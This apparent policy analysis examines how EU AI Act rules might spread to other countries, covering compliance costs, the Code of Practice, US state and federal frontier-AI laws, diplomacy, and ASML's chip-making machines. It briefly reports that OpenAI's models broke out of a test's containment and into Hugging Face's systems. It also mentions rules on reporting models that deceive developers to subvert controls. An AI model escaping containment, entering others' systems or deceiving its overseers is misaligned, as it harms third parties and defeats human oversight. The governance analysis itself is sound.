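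A hypothetical company has a yearly revenue of $50 billion, 15% of it from the EU, and a profit margin of 50%. It earns $25 billion in profit worldwide, including $3.75 billion in the EU. The 15% is an assumption that matches Siegmann and Anderljung's lower estimate of the EU's share of the whole AI market.

Suppose EU law requires tests costing $50 million. The company has to run them to sell in Europe, and the results apply to the same model everywhere, so it saves nothing by creating a separate European version. Now suppose EU law makes the company delay a new model, and the company loses 5% of a year's profit (about 18 days' worth) in every market where the model is delayed. Delaying it worldwide would cost 5% of the company's $25 billion annual profit, or $1.25 billion, while delaying it only in the EU would cost 5% of the $3.75 billion earned there, or about $190 million.

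| Choice | Testing duty | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | $50 million | $1.25 billion |
| Comply only in the EU | $50 million, plus the cost of a second version | About $190 million, plus the cost of a separate release |
| Leave the EU | $3.75 billion a year | $3.75 billion a year |

The company tests once for all markets but delays the release only in Europe. If running a separate European release costs $50 million, limiting the delay to Europe is cheaper whenever a worldwide delay would cost more than about $59 million, which is less than 0.25% of the company's yearly profit. A larger European market wouldn't change the result much. With an EU share of 25%, the European delay would cost about $310 million, still far less than the $1.25 billion cost of a worldwide delay.

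These figures leave out competition, which makes a worldwide delay even less attractive. The company's rivals face the same law in Europe, but if the company also waits in the United States, it may lose American customers to a rival that doesn't.

Leaving the EU is by far the most expensive option, so a threat to leave isn't very credible on financial grounds. Leaving would make sense for a company that expected EU rules to slow its whole research programme and thought that the first company to build AGI would gain far more than $3.75 billion a year. But companies can usually confine a delay to Europe, so even one racing to build AGI has a cheaper option than leaving.

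Duties that cost a lot to apply everywhere are therefore the least likely to spread. These include some of the duties that could matter most for safety, such as holding back a dangerous model or removing an ability that customers pay for. EU rules can lead a company to discover that its model is dangerous, but the company can then protect people in the EU and still sell the dangerous model elsewhere.

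Companies may still apply an expensive EU rule worldwide if it is hard to apply only in Europe. Protecting model weights from theft may cost a great deal, but a company that stores the same weights in several countries gains little by guarding only the European copy. A required change in training could also spread, because the company would otherwise have to train a separate European model. If that second training run cost $1 billion, the imaginary company would make the change worldwide as long as doing so cost less than about $1.2 billion. However, the AI Act mostly lets developers choose their own safeguards, so a company can add a filter for European users instead of changing the model itself.

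Courts and public opinion might also discourage companies from selling less safe versions outside the EU. Suppose a company tells the AI Office that its model is too dangerous to sell without a certain filter, then sells it in Texas without that filter. If someone in Texas used the model to kill people, the report would be powerful evidence against the company. Bradford's point about reputation seems stronger for rules on mass-casualty risks than for most consumer rules, because few companies could justify protecting only Europeans from such risks.

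Even an EU duty that companies follow worldwide has no effect if they would have done the work anyway. Cheap tests are the easiest to apply everywhere, but they are also the ones a careful developer is most likely to run without a law. The EU has most to gain from requiring work that companies would otherwise skip but, once required to do it, wouldn't bother to limit to the EU. Independent evaluation and stronger security are plausible examples.

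### Forecasts from 2022 and the example of the GDPR

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto Brussels effect was likely for parts of the AI Act. They were most confident about AI in medical devices and other regulated products, and thought it plausible for software that manages workers. They expected bans to have little effect abroad, because a ban removes a product from Europe without creating a compliant version that could spread. For foundation models, which the Act now calls general-purpose models, they thought an effect was "likely for some", depending partly on whether the final law covered these models and whether compliance required changes as early as initial training.

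Engler was more sceptical. He agreed that AI in manufactured products would change around the world, but expected foreign companies and governments to help shape the technical standards, so the EU wouldn't set the rules alone. For software, he expected a large effect on international platforms and a small one elsewhere. He also predicted that most websites would tell users when they were talking to a chatbot, because adding a notice costs almost nothing, but he expected this to make little difference.

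The two analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both expect companies to follow a requirement worldwide if it is cheap or can't be met for Europe alone, and to follow the rest only in Europe. Many of their forecasts can't be tested yet, because both mostly discuss the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed those rules. For general-purpose models, one of Siegmann and Anderljung's conditions has been met, because the final Act covers them. The other has not been met, or not clearly, because a developer can comply without training a different model for Europe.

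Both also relied on the GDPR as a precedent. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton undergraduate thesis that found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. No federal law gave Americans these rights, so the finding is good evidence of a de facto effect, though a partial one. In a survey by the consultancy PwC, 68% of American companies expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on complying with the GDPR, and 9% expected to spend more.

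Most of that money went on one-time work, such as building a tool that deletes a user's data. Letting Americans use the same tool costs little extra. In this respect the GDPR resembles the testing duty in the example above, and we can learn much less from it about whether a company would hold back a profitable model worldwide.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Kroet (2025), a Euronews journalist, reported in August 2025 that the Code of Practice had about 26 initial signatories. In September 2026, the list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI was listed separately because it had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which refused to sign in 2025, was still not on the list, and neither were the leading Chinese developers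 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

The signatures show that the leading American developers chose to stay in the EU and comply, at least formally. They are weaker evidence of what these companies would have done otherwise. The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, and the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, so signing may simply be the easiest way to comply.

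xAI's choice is more revealing. The safety chapter contains the Code's most demanding rules on catastrophic risk, yet xAI accepted it and declined the chapters on transparency and copyright. It may have found the safety rules easier to live with than disclosing information about its models or changing how it uses copyrighted material. This fits the idea that safety testing is cheap compared with duties that affect a company's products and data.

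The EU's earlier voluntary code of conduct on illegal hate speech, agreed with the big online platforms, is a hopeful precedent. Google and Facebook applied it worldwide, according to Siegmann and Anderljung. They suggest that a few dominant companies can all adopt the same rule, so none loses out to the others. Frontier AI also has few leading companies, but some of the closest competitors are Chinese and haven't signed the AI code. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was unlikely to reach China because its big technology companies mostly sold at home or already made separate products for foreign markets.

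Labels for AI-generated content may be spreading more easily. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on marking such content. OpenAI has signed it and is extending its hidden watermarks from images to audio. Engler predicted something similar for chatbot notices. Both the labels and the notices do little about existential risk.

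### Products that Europeans got late

Companies have repeatedly released AI products later in Europe than elsewhere. Apple is the best-documented case. In June 2024, it said that its new AI features probably wouldn't reach EU users that year (DW, *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe*, 2024). Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. In September 2025, it complained that other features were late because it couldn't share them with competing products without exposing users' locations (Apple, 2025). A Commission spokesman replied that the law doesn't require companies to lower their privacy or security standards (Fortune, 2025).

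The dispute sharpened in June 2026, when Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that its new assistant wouldn't come to European iPhones and iPads with that year's software, although Europeans would get it on Macs. Apple had proposed an intermediary system that would let rival assistants use the same functions safely. According to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, Apple wanted to launch Siri AI straight away and introduce the intermediary over 18 months. The Commission saw this as a request for an 18-month exemption from the law and refused. Its spokesman said the delay was Apple's decision alone (Chan, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026).

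Each side has an interest in blaming the other, but they agree that Apple withheld the product from some devices in the EU and left it unchanged in the rest of the world. This supports Siegmann and Anderljung, who had expected much of the DMA to have only a weak effect outside Europe.

Other companies have made similar choices for different legal reasons. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) describes how Meta postponed upgrades to its AI product in Europe in 2024 over the GDPR, the same law that had led many websites to give Americans new rights. OpenAI held back a new ChatGPT feature in the EU that year and reportedly blamed EU rules, including the AI Act. Press reports pointed to the Act's ban on AI that infers people's emotions, but the connection was doubtful because that ban applies only in workplaces and schools. OpenAI released the feature in the EU in October.

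These cases show that companies can split AI products by region and are willing to do so when complying everywhere would be costly, as the calculation predicts. None of the cases concerned the AI Act's safety duties for frontier models. No company has yet publicly faced that choice over the safety duties, because a release doesn't normally need the Commission's approval.

### Whether safety practices changed

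OpenAI's documents allow a partial comparison between what it does under the Code and what it would have done anyway. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is both a public summary of its safety framework under the Code and the framework that California's law requires. OpenAI would have had little reason to write this particular document without the EU and California rules.

But much of the content is older. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. That framework dates from 2023, before the AI Act was final, and OpenAI says it sometimes goes further than the law. In the new document, OpenAI also credits METR, which evaluates AI models, with first proposing company policies of this kind. OpenAI would almost certainly be testing whether its models could help with biological weapons or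 cyberattacks even if the EU had never written a Code.

OpenAI's coverage of manipulation is more likely to reflect EU influence. The new framework covers the same four dangers as the Code, and OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for three of them. For manipulation, it says that its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI seems to have included manipulation to satisfy a rule, though it doesn't say so in the document. If so, the Code has led OpenAI to add manipulation to its risk assessment, but not yet to assess it in much depth.

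The framework doesn't set a lower standard for users outside Europe. OpenAI says it won't release a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high, and it makes no exception for the American market. In some cases the framework also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, where it's unclear whether the AI Act applies. Both are what one would hope to see from a Brussels effect, but the framework is also meant to comply with California's law, so we can't tell from it which law made the difference. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum 2025) compares the Brussels effect with a view of the AI Act as one approach among several, whose makers deal with regulators elsewhere in a more cooperative and open-ended way. A single document written for both EU and Californian law fits that description fairly well.

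In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its approach to safety and security "in line with the EU framework". But it didn't name a test or safeguard that it would otherwise have left out. It also had reason to sound cooperative, because the European Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers two days later. The Commission says the AI Office has held technical discussions with developers since 2025 to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Those discussions may have changed more than the published frameworks show, but neither the Commission nor the developers have released enough detail to check.

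EU rules may also change a company's written policies without much changing how it develops and tests its models. OpenAI's framework had been public for two months when the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The framework already listed loss of control as a systemic risk and committed the company to monitoring for safety incidents. The containment of a test failed, and to prevent the next such failure the EU would have to influence how OpenAI runs its tests in California.

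## How EU law and diplomacy influence other governments

American law applies directly to what OpenAI does in its test environments in California, and EU law may not. If the EU led American lawmakers to adopt similar rules, those rules would also apply to models that a company keeps for its own research. This de jure Brussels effect could therefore matter more for existential risk than anything the AI Office does to products sold in Europe. The effect is hard to prove, though, because two governments that worry about the same technology may write similar laws independently.

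### How one government's law shapes another's

The simplest way for lawmakers to borrow from a foreign law is to copy its text. This is also the easiest to detect, because unusual definitions, and sometimes mistakes, appear in both laws. More often, lawmakers borrow a concept, such as extra duties for models above a compute threshold, and write their own rules around it. They can also wait to see how a foreign law works in practice, then adopt the parts that worked or drop their own plans if it went badly.

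Companies can also spread EU law by lobbying other governments to copy it. A developer that already has to test its models for the EU loses little if its home government requires the same tests, and it gains if the new law also binds a rival that had been skipping them. It also has a reason to oppose a home rule that differs slightly from the EU's, since it would have to do similar work twice. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) lists corporate lobbying among the reasons governments imitate EU law, along with political pressure to catch up with technology.

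The GDPR spread partly because, as Crum points out, countries wanted data to keep flowing to and from the EU. The GDPR lets data leave the EU most freely for countries whose privacy protection the Commission considers adequate, so a government that passed a similar law could make data transfers easier for its companies. Brazil's data protection law of 2020 is one of the results. The AI Act gives governments no similar incentive to copy it, because an American developer has to comply with it in Europe whatever the law says in California.

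### The American laws and the EU Code compared

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 start to apply in January 2027, though the main duties in Illinois begin a year later. METR (2026), which compares the state laws with the EU rules, is the main source for the comparison below.

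| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Above 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions in both directions |
| Safety framework | Public | Public and more detailed | Public, from 2028 | Goes to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
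| Outside checks | Company discloses whether it used any | Same | Yearly audit of procedures, from 2028 | Independent evaluation of the model in many cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by a Washington think tank, compares the EU Code with eight other laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds the same four elements in all nine: a written safety framework, publication of at least part of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The Code and the three state laws also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

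EU law covers more models and more kinds of harm than the American state laws do. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, is above the EU threshold but well below the American one. The state laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, whereas EU law also counts manipulation, violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure. The penalties differ even more. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion.

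But the state laws are stricter in some ways that matter for loss of control. Every three months, California's large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of models, which is where the EU's authority is least certain. California also requires developers to report any incident in which a model deceives them to subvert their controls. The AI Act might not require that report if no harm resulted. Because California makes the frameworks public and can fine a company for breaking its own, outsiders can check a company's promises against its behaviour, whereas under the Code often only the AI Office can.

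### Where the American rules came from

SB 53's drafters trace it mainly to events in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who also wrote SB 53. Newsom also set up a working group on frontier models. Wiener's office, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, begins its account of SB 53 with the veto and the working group. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the same origin. In an earlier analysis, the committee says it strengthened the bill with further recommendations from the working group's report.

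CSIS traces the compute threshold to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the California law as a blueprint for other states. Other American lawmakers then copied it. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes how Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments brought New York's law closer to SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a draft federal bill from mid-2026 "closely" tracks the three state laws.

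European influence is still possible. The AI Act was final before Wiener introduced SB 53, and drafts of the Code were public from late 2024, so his staff could have read both. But the Americans and the Europeans both drew on the companies' own safety policies, so similarities between their rules don't show that one copied the other. CSIS describes a "coevolution between governments and companies", in which the bills that mirrored existing practice became law and the tougher ones failed. Anthropic published a model transparency framework in 2025 for lawmakers to use at state, federal or international level.

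The clearest case of a company promoting EU rules in California is OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom. It proposed that California treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. However, OpenAI was offering the Code as a substitute for separate Californian duties, and SB 53 as passed does not accept it as one.

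On this evidence, California would probably have passed something close to SB 53 without the EU. The EU may have had a modest effect by making the law easier to pass, since companies that already had to write a safety framework for the EU could not easily argue that a similar one for California was too burdensome. American politicians also seem to learn more from American experience than from Europe's. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, argues that safety rules won't cost the United States its lead over China, and cites as evidence that California still has many of the top AI companies after almost a year of SB 53 (Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). She could have cited Europe, where the same companies still sell their products under stricter rules.

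The Trump administration's brief interest in compulsory checks on AI models also arose independently of the EU. It followed Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that the White House then considered a government review of such models before release, but settled for a voluntary scheme in June 2026.

### South Korea, Canada and Colorado

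South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, borrows concepts from the EU's law. Like that law, it places extra duties on AI in sensitive areas such as health care and lending, and it makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative. It also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks, though the threshold for that duty is the American one, 10²⁶ operations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Such a fine is too small to matter much to a frontier developer, so the law can change a developer's behaviour only if the company wants to stay on good terms with the Korean government.

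Canada came close to adopting an EU-style AI law. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, would have regulated "high-impact" systems, and in 2023 the government proposed amendments on general-purpose AI, partly to align the bill with the EU's rules. Critics complained that it left too much for officials to decide later. The bill died in January 2025 because Prime Minister Justin Trudeau resigned and Parliament was suspended, not because Canada had rejected the European model. The next government's AI minister, Evan Solomon, then said he wanted less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits.

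Colorado's 2024 law on "high-risk" AI was probably the American law most similar to the EU's AI Act. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that relies mainly on notices to the people affected, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The EU also postponed its own rules for high-risk uses in 2026, through the Digital Omnibus. Foreign lawmakers who were watching the EU as a testing ground could easily conclude that this part of the Act was too difficult even for the EU.

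These cases mostly concern ordinary uses of AI. Rules like the EU's on catastrophic risk have had more success abroad, though the EU may not have inspired them. They have probably done better because they bind only a handful of rich companies, which already do much of what the rules require.

### Whether Washington will override the states

If Congress cancelled the state laws and put nothing in their place, the best prospect for EU-style rules in the United States would disappear. Congress had not done this as of early December 2026. In 2025, Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which passed the House, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Trahan writes that the White House then failed to get the ban into a defence bill.

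Since then the administration has tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast notes that none of these moves is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to cancel state law, and courts have not yet settled the question.

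The most serious proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law it would displace. In return, it would create federal duties that in places go beyond the EU's:

- Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit.
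- The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one.

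The EU lacks the third power, or at least can't use it against an internal model in California. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would cancel state laws immediately, while the market for outside auditors would take years to build. The override would also be permanent, whereas the preceding draft limited it to three years.

In November Trahan changed her position and now wants "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would stay in force and federal law would override weaker ones. Her planned new version would also place independent evaluators inside the largest companies and require developers to report near misses, which the EU's rules do not. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this could lead to a federal standard and closer ties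 to Europe. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

If a federal law does pass, the EU's best chance to influence US rules may come after the vote. The July bill would give a new official in the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and would direct companies to draw on widely accepted international approaches. An official with a deadline and few staff might well borrow from the Code of Practice, which already covers much of what the requirements would address. Aird described this kind of borrowing in 2022.

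### Whether more copying would help

Almada and Radu think the AI Act may spread to other countries, and they worry that its product safety approach would spread with it. They argue that the EU has no general authority to pass laws protecting fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its authority over the single market and modeled it on its product safety laws. Under those laws, a company checks that its product meets certain requirements before selling it. Private standards bodies work out the technical details, and the authorities can take a faulty product off the market.

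This works fairly well for toys and lifts, where a regulator can estimate the risk by multiplying the likelihood of an accident by its severity. But some harms to people's rights don't fit that calculation, for instance when many small acts of discrimination add up to a serious injustice. Foreign governments that copy the Act would copy this weakness, and the EU might then find it harder to correct through a treaty. Copying the Act also wouldn't give them the EU's decades of experience with product safety law.

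The article dates from February 2024 and is mostly about rights, so only part of it applies to existential risk. Deaths from a biological weapon fit the product safety formula better than discrimination does, but loss of control fits it badly because nobody knows how likely it is. If reasonable estimates run from one in a thousand to one in ten, the calculated risk varies by a factor of 100, and a company that picks its own figure can justify almost any decision. The template also starts from the sale of a product, which is why the EU has trouble regulating models that are never sold. California started from the developer and covers internal use better. For frontier AI, then, a government might do better to adopt the Code's tests without copying the Act's structure.

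Crum doubts that any one government will set the world's rules for AI. He applies the theory of experimentalist governance, developed by the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, in which several governments face a common problem that none of them knows how to solve. Each tries its own approach, watches the others, and copies what seems to work, so the EU learns from other governments as much as they learn from it. Crum thinks the theory fits AI better than it fit privacy, because the risks are so uncertain and the AI Act leaves much open, specifying procedures more than results.

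Crum made this argument in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53, and the laws passed since then fit it well. California added reports on internal use, New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added audits. If the EU copied California's duty to report deceptive models, or Trahan's proposal on near misses, that would be the kind of mutual learning he describes. So far, the evidence is mainly of governments trying different things. To learn from each other, they need to see results, but the AI Office has published very few, and regulators outside the EU haven't read the Model Reports it receives.

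Crum, like Aird, suggests that even a failed EU experiment could matter. But learning from experiments takes time, and if transformative AI arrives soon, there may be only one or two rounds of learning first.

Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator now at Stanford, was more pessimistic in November 2025. He regards the Brussels effect as passive, while the United States and China actively use subsidies and export controls. He also warns that Europe may no longer be other countries' preferred model. He proposes a "Brussels Agenda", in which Europe would defend human rights and the rule of law, help set global standards, and protect the system in which companies, researchers and civil society share in governing the internet. His diagnosis seems sound, but the agenda covers digital policy in general, and he doesn't explain how Europe would get the United States or China to accept limits on frontier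 AI.

### Summits, treaties and safety institutes

International diplomacy on frontier AI began in earnest in November 2023, when Britain convened a summit at Bletchley Park. The EU, the United States and China all signed a declaration there that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and 20 companies eventually signed. Through the Code, the EU later turned a similar promise into a way of complying with binding law, which no other summit participant had done by mid-2025.

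The one summit held in the EU, the AI Action Summit, moved the discussion away from safety. France hosted it with India in Paris in February 2025. According to CSIS, the summits have since turned towards investment, adoption and national sovereignty, as at India's AI Impact Summit in 2026. Crum notes that all EU member states and China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement echoed many of the concerns behind the AI Act but did not present the Act as a model. The EU does not seem to have used its turn as host to get stronger commitments on catastrophic risk, and France had reasons not to seek them, such as its interest in promoting the French AI company Mistral.

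The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI and opened it for signature in September 2024. The EU signed it, as did Britain and the United States under Biden. The EU strongly influenced the text, and Almada and Radu criticised it during the negotiations for steering the treaty towards the approach of the AI Act. The treaty does little about frontier AI. It leaves out national defence, lets governments exempt national security, and allows each country to choose how it deals with private companies. The United States has not ratified the treaty, so it isn't bound by it.

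The network of AI safety institutes is more technical and perhaps more useful. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, set it up in 2024 to develop common ways of testing models. The AI Office represents the EU. Like the American and British institutes, the network has since dropped "safety" from its name. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have agreed to protect it. In principle, the EU could therefore use its legal powers to demand evidence, and the British institute, which has more experience of testing, could help interpret it. There is no public sign that this has happened.

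### A coalition of middle powers

Some people want countries that can't build frontier AI alone to bargain together. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to cooperate instead of each seeking favour with a great power, and his argument included AI. Mok also wants Europe to work with like-minded democracies, and suggests bringing in Britain as a "free agent".

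Joining with other countries would considerably increase the EU's economic leverage. Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have an economy about two thirds the size of the EU's. If the EU accounts for 15% of a frontier company's revenue, a coalition of the EU and these five countries might account for about 25%. The hypothetical company with $25 billion in annual revenue would then lose $6.25 billion a year by leaving, instead of $3.75 billion. But if the coalition made the company delay a model, delaying it only in those countries would still cost far less than delaying it everywhere.

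The coalition would have other means of pressure, including ASML's machines and the Japanese and South Korean firms that supply chip makers. But it would be hard to hold together. Britain wouldn't sign even the Paris statement, South Korea has chosen tiny fines, and any member could try to get new models early by offering easier terms. The most realistic version may be a few regulators agreeing on the same tests and incident reports. Companies would have somewhat less paperwork and regulators would see problems sooner, but the regulators couldn't veto what American or Chinese companies develop.

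### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, have begun to discuss AI directly. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included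 this.

There is no public sign that the EU had any part in either round of talks. It also had no obvious claim to a role, since it has no AI developer at the level of the leaders and no authority over its members' armies. This is the strongest evidence against the EU's diplomatic importance, because its advocates have argued for years that it could bring the two rivals together, and the rivals apparently met without its help.

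So far, though, they have agreed on very little that anyone could check. A channel for reporting incidents needs a definition of an incident, a reporting deadline and some idea of what to include. The EU's Code contains all three, and EU officials have spent months arguing with OpenAI about how they apply to real events. California's competing template may suit the Americans better. It also covers deceptive models, so it would arguably work better for loss of control.

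If the two governments wanted to verify limits on training or testing, they would also need inspectors. The AI Office has the legal powers to inspect, but still has little practical experience of doing so. The history of arms control isn't encouraging for a European role either. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Americans and Soviets inspected each other. West European governments had to let Soviet inspectors visit American bases on their soil, but supplied none of the inspectors who checked the Soviet side.

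Control over market access is probably the most useful thing the EU could add to an agreement between the US and China on minimum AI safeguards. The EU could require the same safeguards of every model sold in Europe, including those from developers in other countries. Commercial AI companies would then have less reason to relocate to evade the agreement. This would not help with military projects or models that are never sold, and it depends on the US and China reaching an agreement first.

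Europe might have more influence as a place where the United States and China are both willing to talk. China signed the Paris statement, and its 2025 plan for global AI governance supports a leading role for the United Nations, according to Mok. The American plan of the same month criticizes Chinese influence in international bodies. The EU belongs to or works with most of these bodies and has working relations with both governments. But it is an ally of the United States, and Crum thinks that Chinese interest in regulatory cooperation has fallen since DeepSeek's success made China more confident in its own AI.

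## Europe's control over chip-making machines

The machines that print advanced chips are probably the European product that the United States or China would find hardest to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. A shortage of these machines would affect every developer that needs new chips, including those the AI Act may not reach because they train models for an army or never sell their models.

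### How the machines work

A lithography machine shines light onto a mask that carries part of a chip's design. Lenses or mirrors then project a shrunken image of the mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. A standard formula gives the finest line the machine can print in one pass:

finest line ≈ k × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k is about 0.3 in a well-run factory. The older method uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The best DUV machines have a numerical aperture of 1.35 and can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres, so a machine with an aperture of 0.33 can print lines about 12 nanometres wide.

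A chip maker without EUV can print finer patterns with DUV machines by multi-patterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them one after another. Getting from 43 nanometres to 12 takes about four passes. Each pass uses machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last, so the factory makes fewer chips and more of them are faulty. A country without EUV can make some advanced chips, but it will struggle to make them cheaply or in large numbers.

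ASML relies on specialist suppliers, above all the German companies Zeiss, which makes the optics, and Trumpf, which makes the laser. The laser alone has 457,329 parts, according to Negele and colleagues. They add that the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon spent billions of dollars trying to build EUV machines and failed.

### From a machine to a trained model

A new machine affects AI only after several other companies have done their own work. The times below are rough estimates, and some steps can overlap.

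| Step | Who controls it | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Build the machine | ASML and its suppliers; the Dutch government licenses exports | A year or more from order to delivery |
| Install it and start production | Chip makers, above all TSMC in Taiwan | About 6 months |
| Make and package the chips | TSMC, using designs from companies such as Nvidia and memory largely from South Korea | 4 to 6 months |
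| Put the chips in a data centre | Mostly American cloud companies | 1 to 3 months if the building is ready |
| Train and test a model | Frontier developers | 3 to 9 months |

If the Dutch government blocked the export of a finished machine today, the lost chip production would take 14 to 24 months to affect a new AI model. The effect would also be small at first, because the chip maker would keep all its existing machines. A company that had 100 machines and planned to add 20 a year would have 100 after two years instead of 140, so its output would be 29% below plan but no lower than today.

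If EUV machines ran short, chip makers could also protect the supply of AI chips by printing fewer chips for phones. Suppose an EUV machine exposes 100 wafers an hour on average, each wafer needs 20 EUV passes, and each finished wafer yields 30 good AI chips. One machine could do the EUV printing for about 1.3 million AI chips a year. Chip makers already have a few hundred of these machines, so a refusal to sell more might take years to limit AI, and a shortage of memory or packaging could easily limit it first.

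A refusal to service installed machines would take effect faster. ASML keeps engineers at its customers' factories full time to calibrate the machines and swap parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of a US bill on the subject, reports that some experts think China's most advanced factories would lose the use of all their foreign tools within a year without this help. On the estimates in the table, the effect could reach a new AI model as little as eight months after the first machines failed.

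But ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop so abruptly. Most of ASML's service engineers in China are Chinese, and the factories could hire them. Spare parts would be a bigger problem, since DUV machines regularly need new lasers, which come mainly from ASML's American subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton. A Beijing company might supply some replacements, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. Nobody seems to know how long these parts would keep the machines running.

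Neither kind of refusal would affect chips that are already in data centres. Developers could go on training models with them for years.

### The block on sales to China

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government licensed a first sale in 2018, but American officials lobbied against it and the government let the licence lapse the following year. In 2023 the government restricted exports of some of the better DUV machines, and in 2024 it extended the restrictions to older models that the United States had already begun to control. Negele and colleagues attribute both the EUV block and the later DUV limits to American pressure.

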